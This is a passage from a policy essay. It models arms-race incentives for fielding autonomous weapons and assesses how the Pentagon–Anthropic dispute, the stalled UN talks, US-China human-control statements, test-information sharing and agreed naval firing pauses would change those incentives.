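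The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights, but the maker of a model often knows more about its faults than the buyer does. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which gives other suppliers a strong reason to keep similar doubts to themselves. The June memorandum adds to the pressure. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy. If suppliers don't share their doubts, the Pentagon will probably overestimate *p*.

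The case provides less evidence about rivalry between states. No account of it shows that the Pentagon had a particular autonomous weapon ready and needed Claude to operate it. The disagreement was about who decides when such a weapon is good enough.

### What shared limits could change

An international agreement can make hasty fielding less attractive in two ways. It can reduce *D*, by making each state less afraid of what its rival is doing, or raise *L*, by making failures worse for the state that fielded the weapon. Reducing *D* usually requires a way to verify that the rival is complying.

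The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet done either. Countries began the process in 2013, and a UN policy paper later called for a binding treaty by 2026. The review conference in November 2026 did not produce one and only extended the talks by two years. The talks take place under the convention on conventional weapons, which works by consensus, so any major military power can block a ban.

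A treaty would raise *L* for governments that care about their legal reputation, because a mistaken attack by a banned weapon would also breach international law. By itself, it would do little to raise *D*, because the convention has no inspectors who could check whether a drone waits for approval. A ban on weapons that target people might be somewhat easier to enforce than a general requirement of human control, since investigators could examine drones recovered after an attack, but they would learn only about weapons that had already been used.

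The US-China statements on human control are narrower, but they concern the two states whose fears matter most. If each believed the other's promise at Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions, *D* would fall for both. *L* might rise a little, because a government that broke such a promise and then had an accident would look dishonest as well as careless. But neither state can check the other's promise, so neither has much reason to slow down.

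Scharre proposes that states share some information about how they test AI weapons. This fits the race model fairly well, because states could do so without revealing how capable the weapons are. He thinks visible spending on test ranges and safety research would be more convincing than statements about testing, which are easy to make. A rival could partly verify this spending, since staff and buildings are harder to fake. If the rival concluded that the other side would not field a weapon soon, *D* would fall. The cuts to the American testing office instead signal less commitment to testing.

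He also quotes a 2021 recommendation by the US National Security Commission on AI. The commission expected Russia and China to test their systems less than the United States before fielding them, and it wanted the United States to warn them that unsafe weapons could accidentally escalate a conflict. Such a warning is meant to raise a rival's estimate of *L*, and it requires no verification. It would be less persuasive in Beijing because American leaders also say that delay is the greater danger.

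Rival armed forces have no equivalent of a stock exchange to impose circuit breakers on them, so they would have to agree on such automatic pauses themselves. Scharre's 2021 article does not describe a military version, but two navies could, for example, agree that their uncrewed boats will stop firing for ten minutes after any shooting between them, so that officers can talk.

Such a pause would mainly reduce *L*, because an error would do less damage before people could intervene. That is a benefit, but it also makes fielding more attractive. If the pause cut *L* from 20 to 12 and the loss from waiting was 10, the first version of the fielding rule would lower the threshold from 33 percent to about 9 percent. The navies might field less reliable boats because they trusted the pause to limit the damage from errors.

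A pause is easier to verify than a promise about software because each side could see whether the other's boats had stopped. But neither side could check this until the shooting had started. Joint trials in peacetime, with unarmed boats and observers from both navies, would give some evidence beforehand, although either side could load different software the next day.
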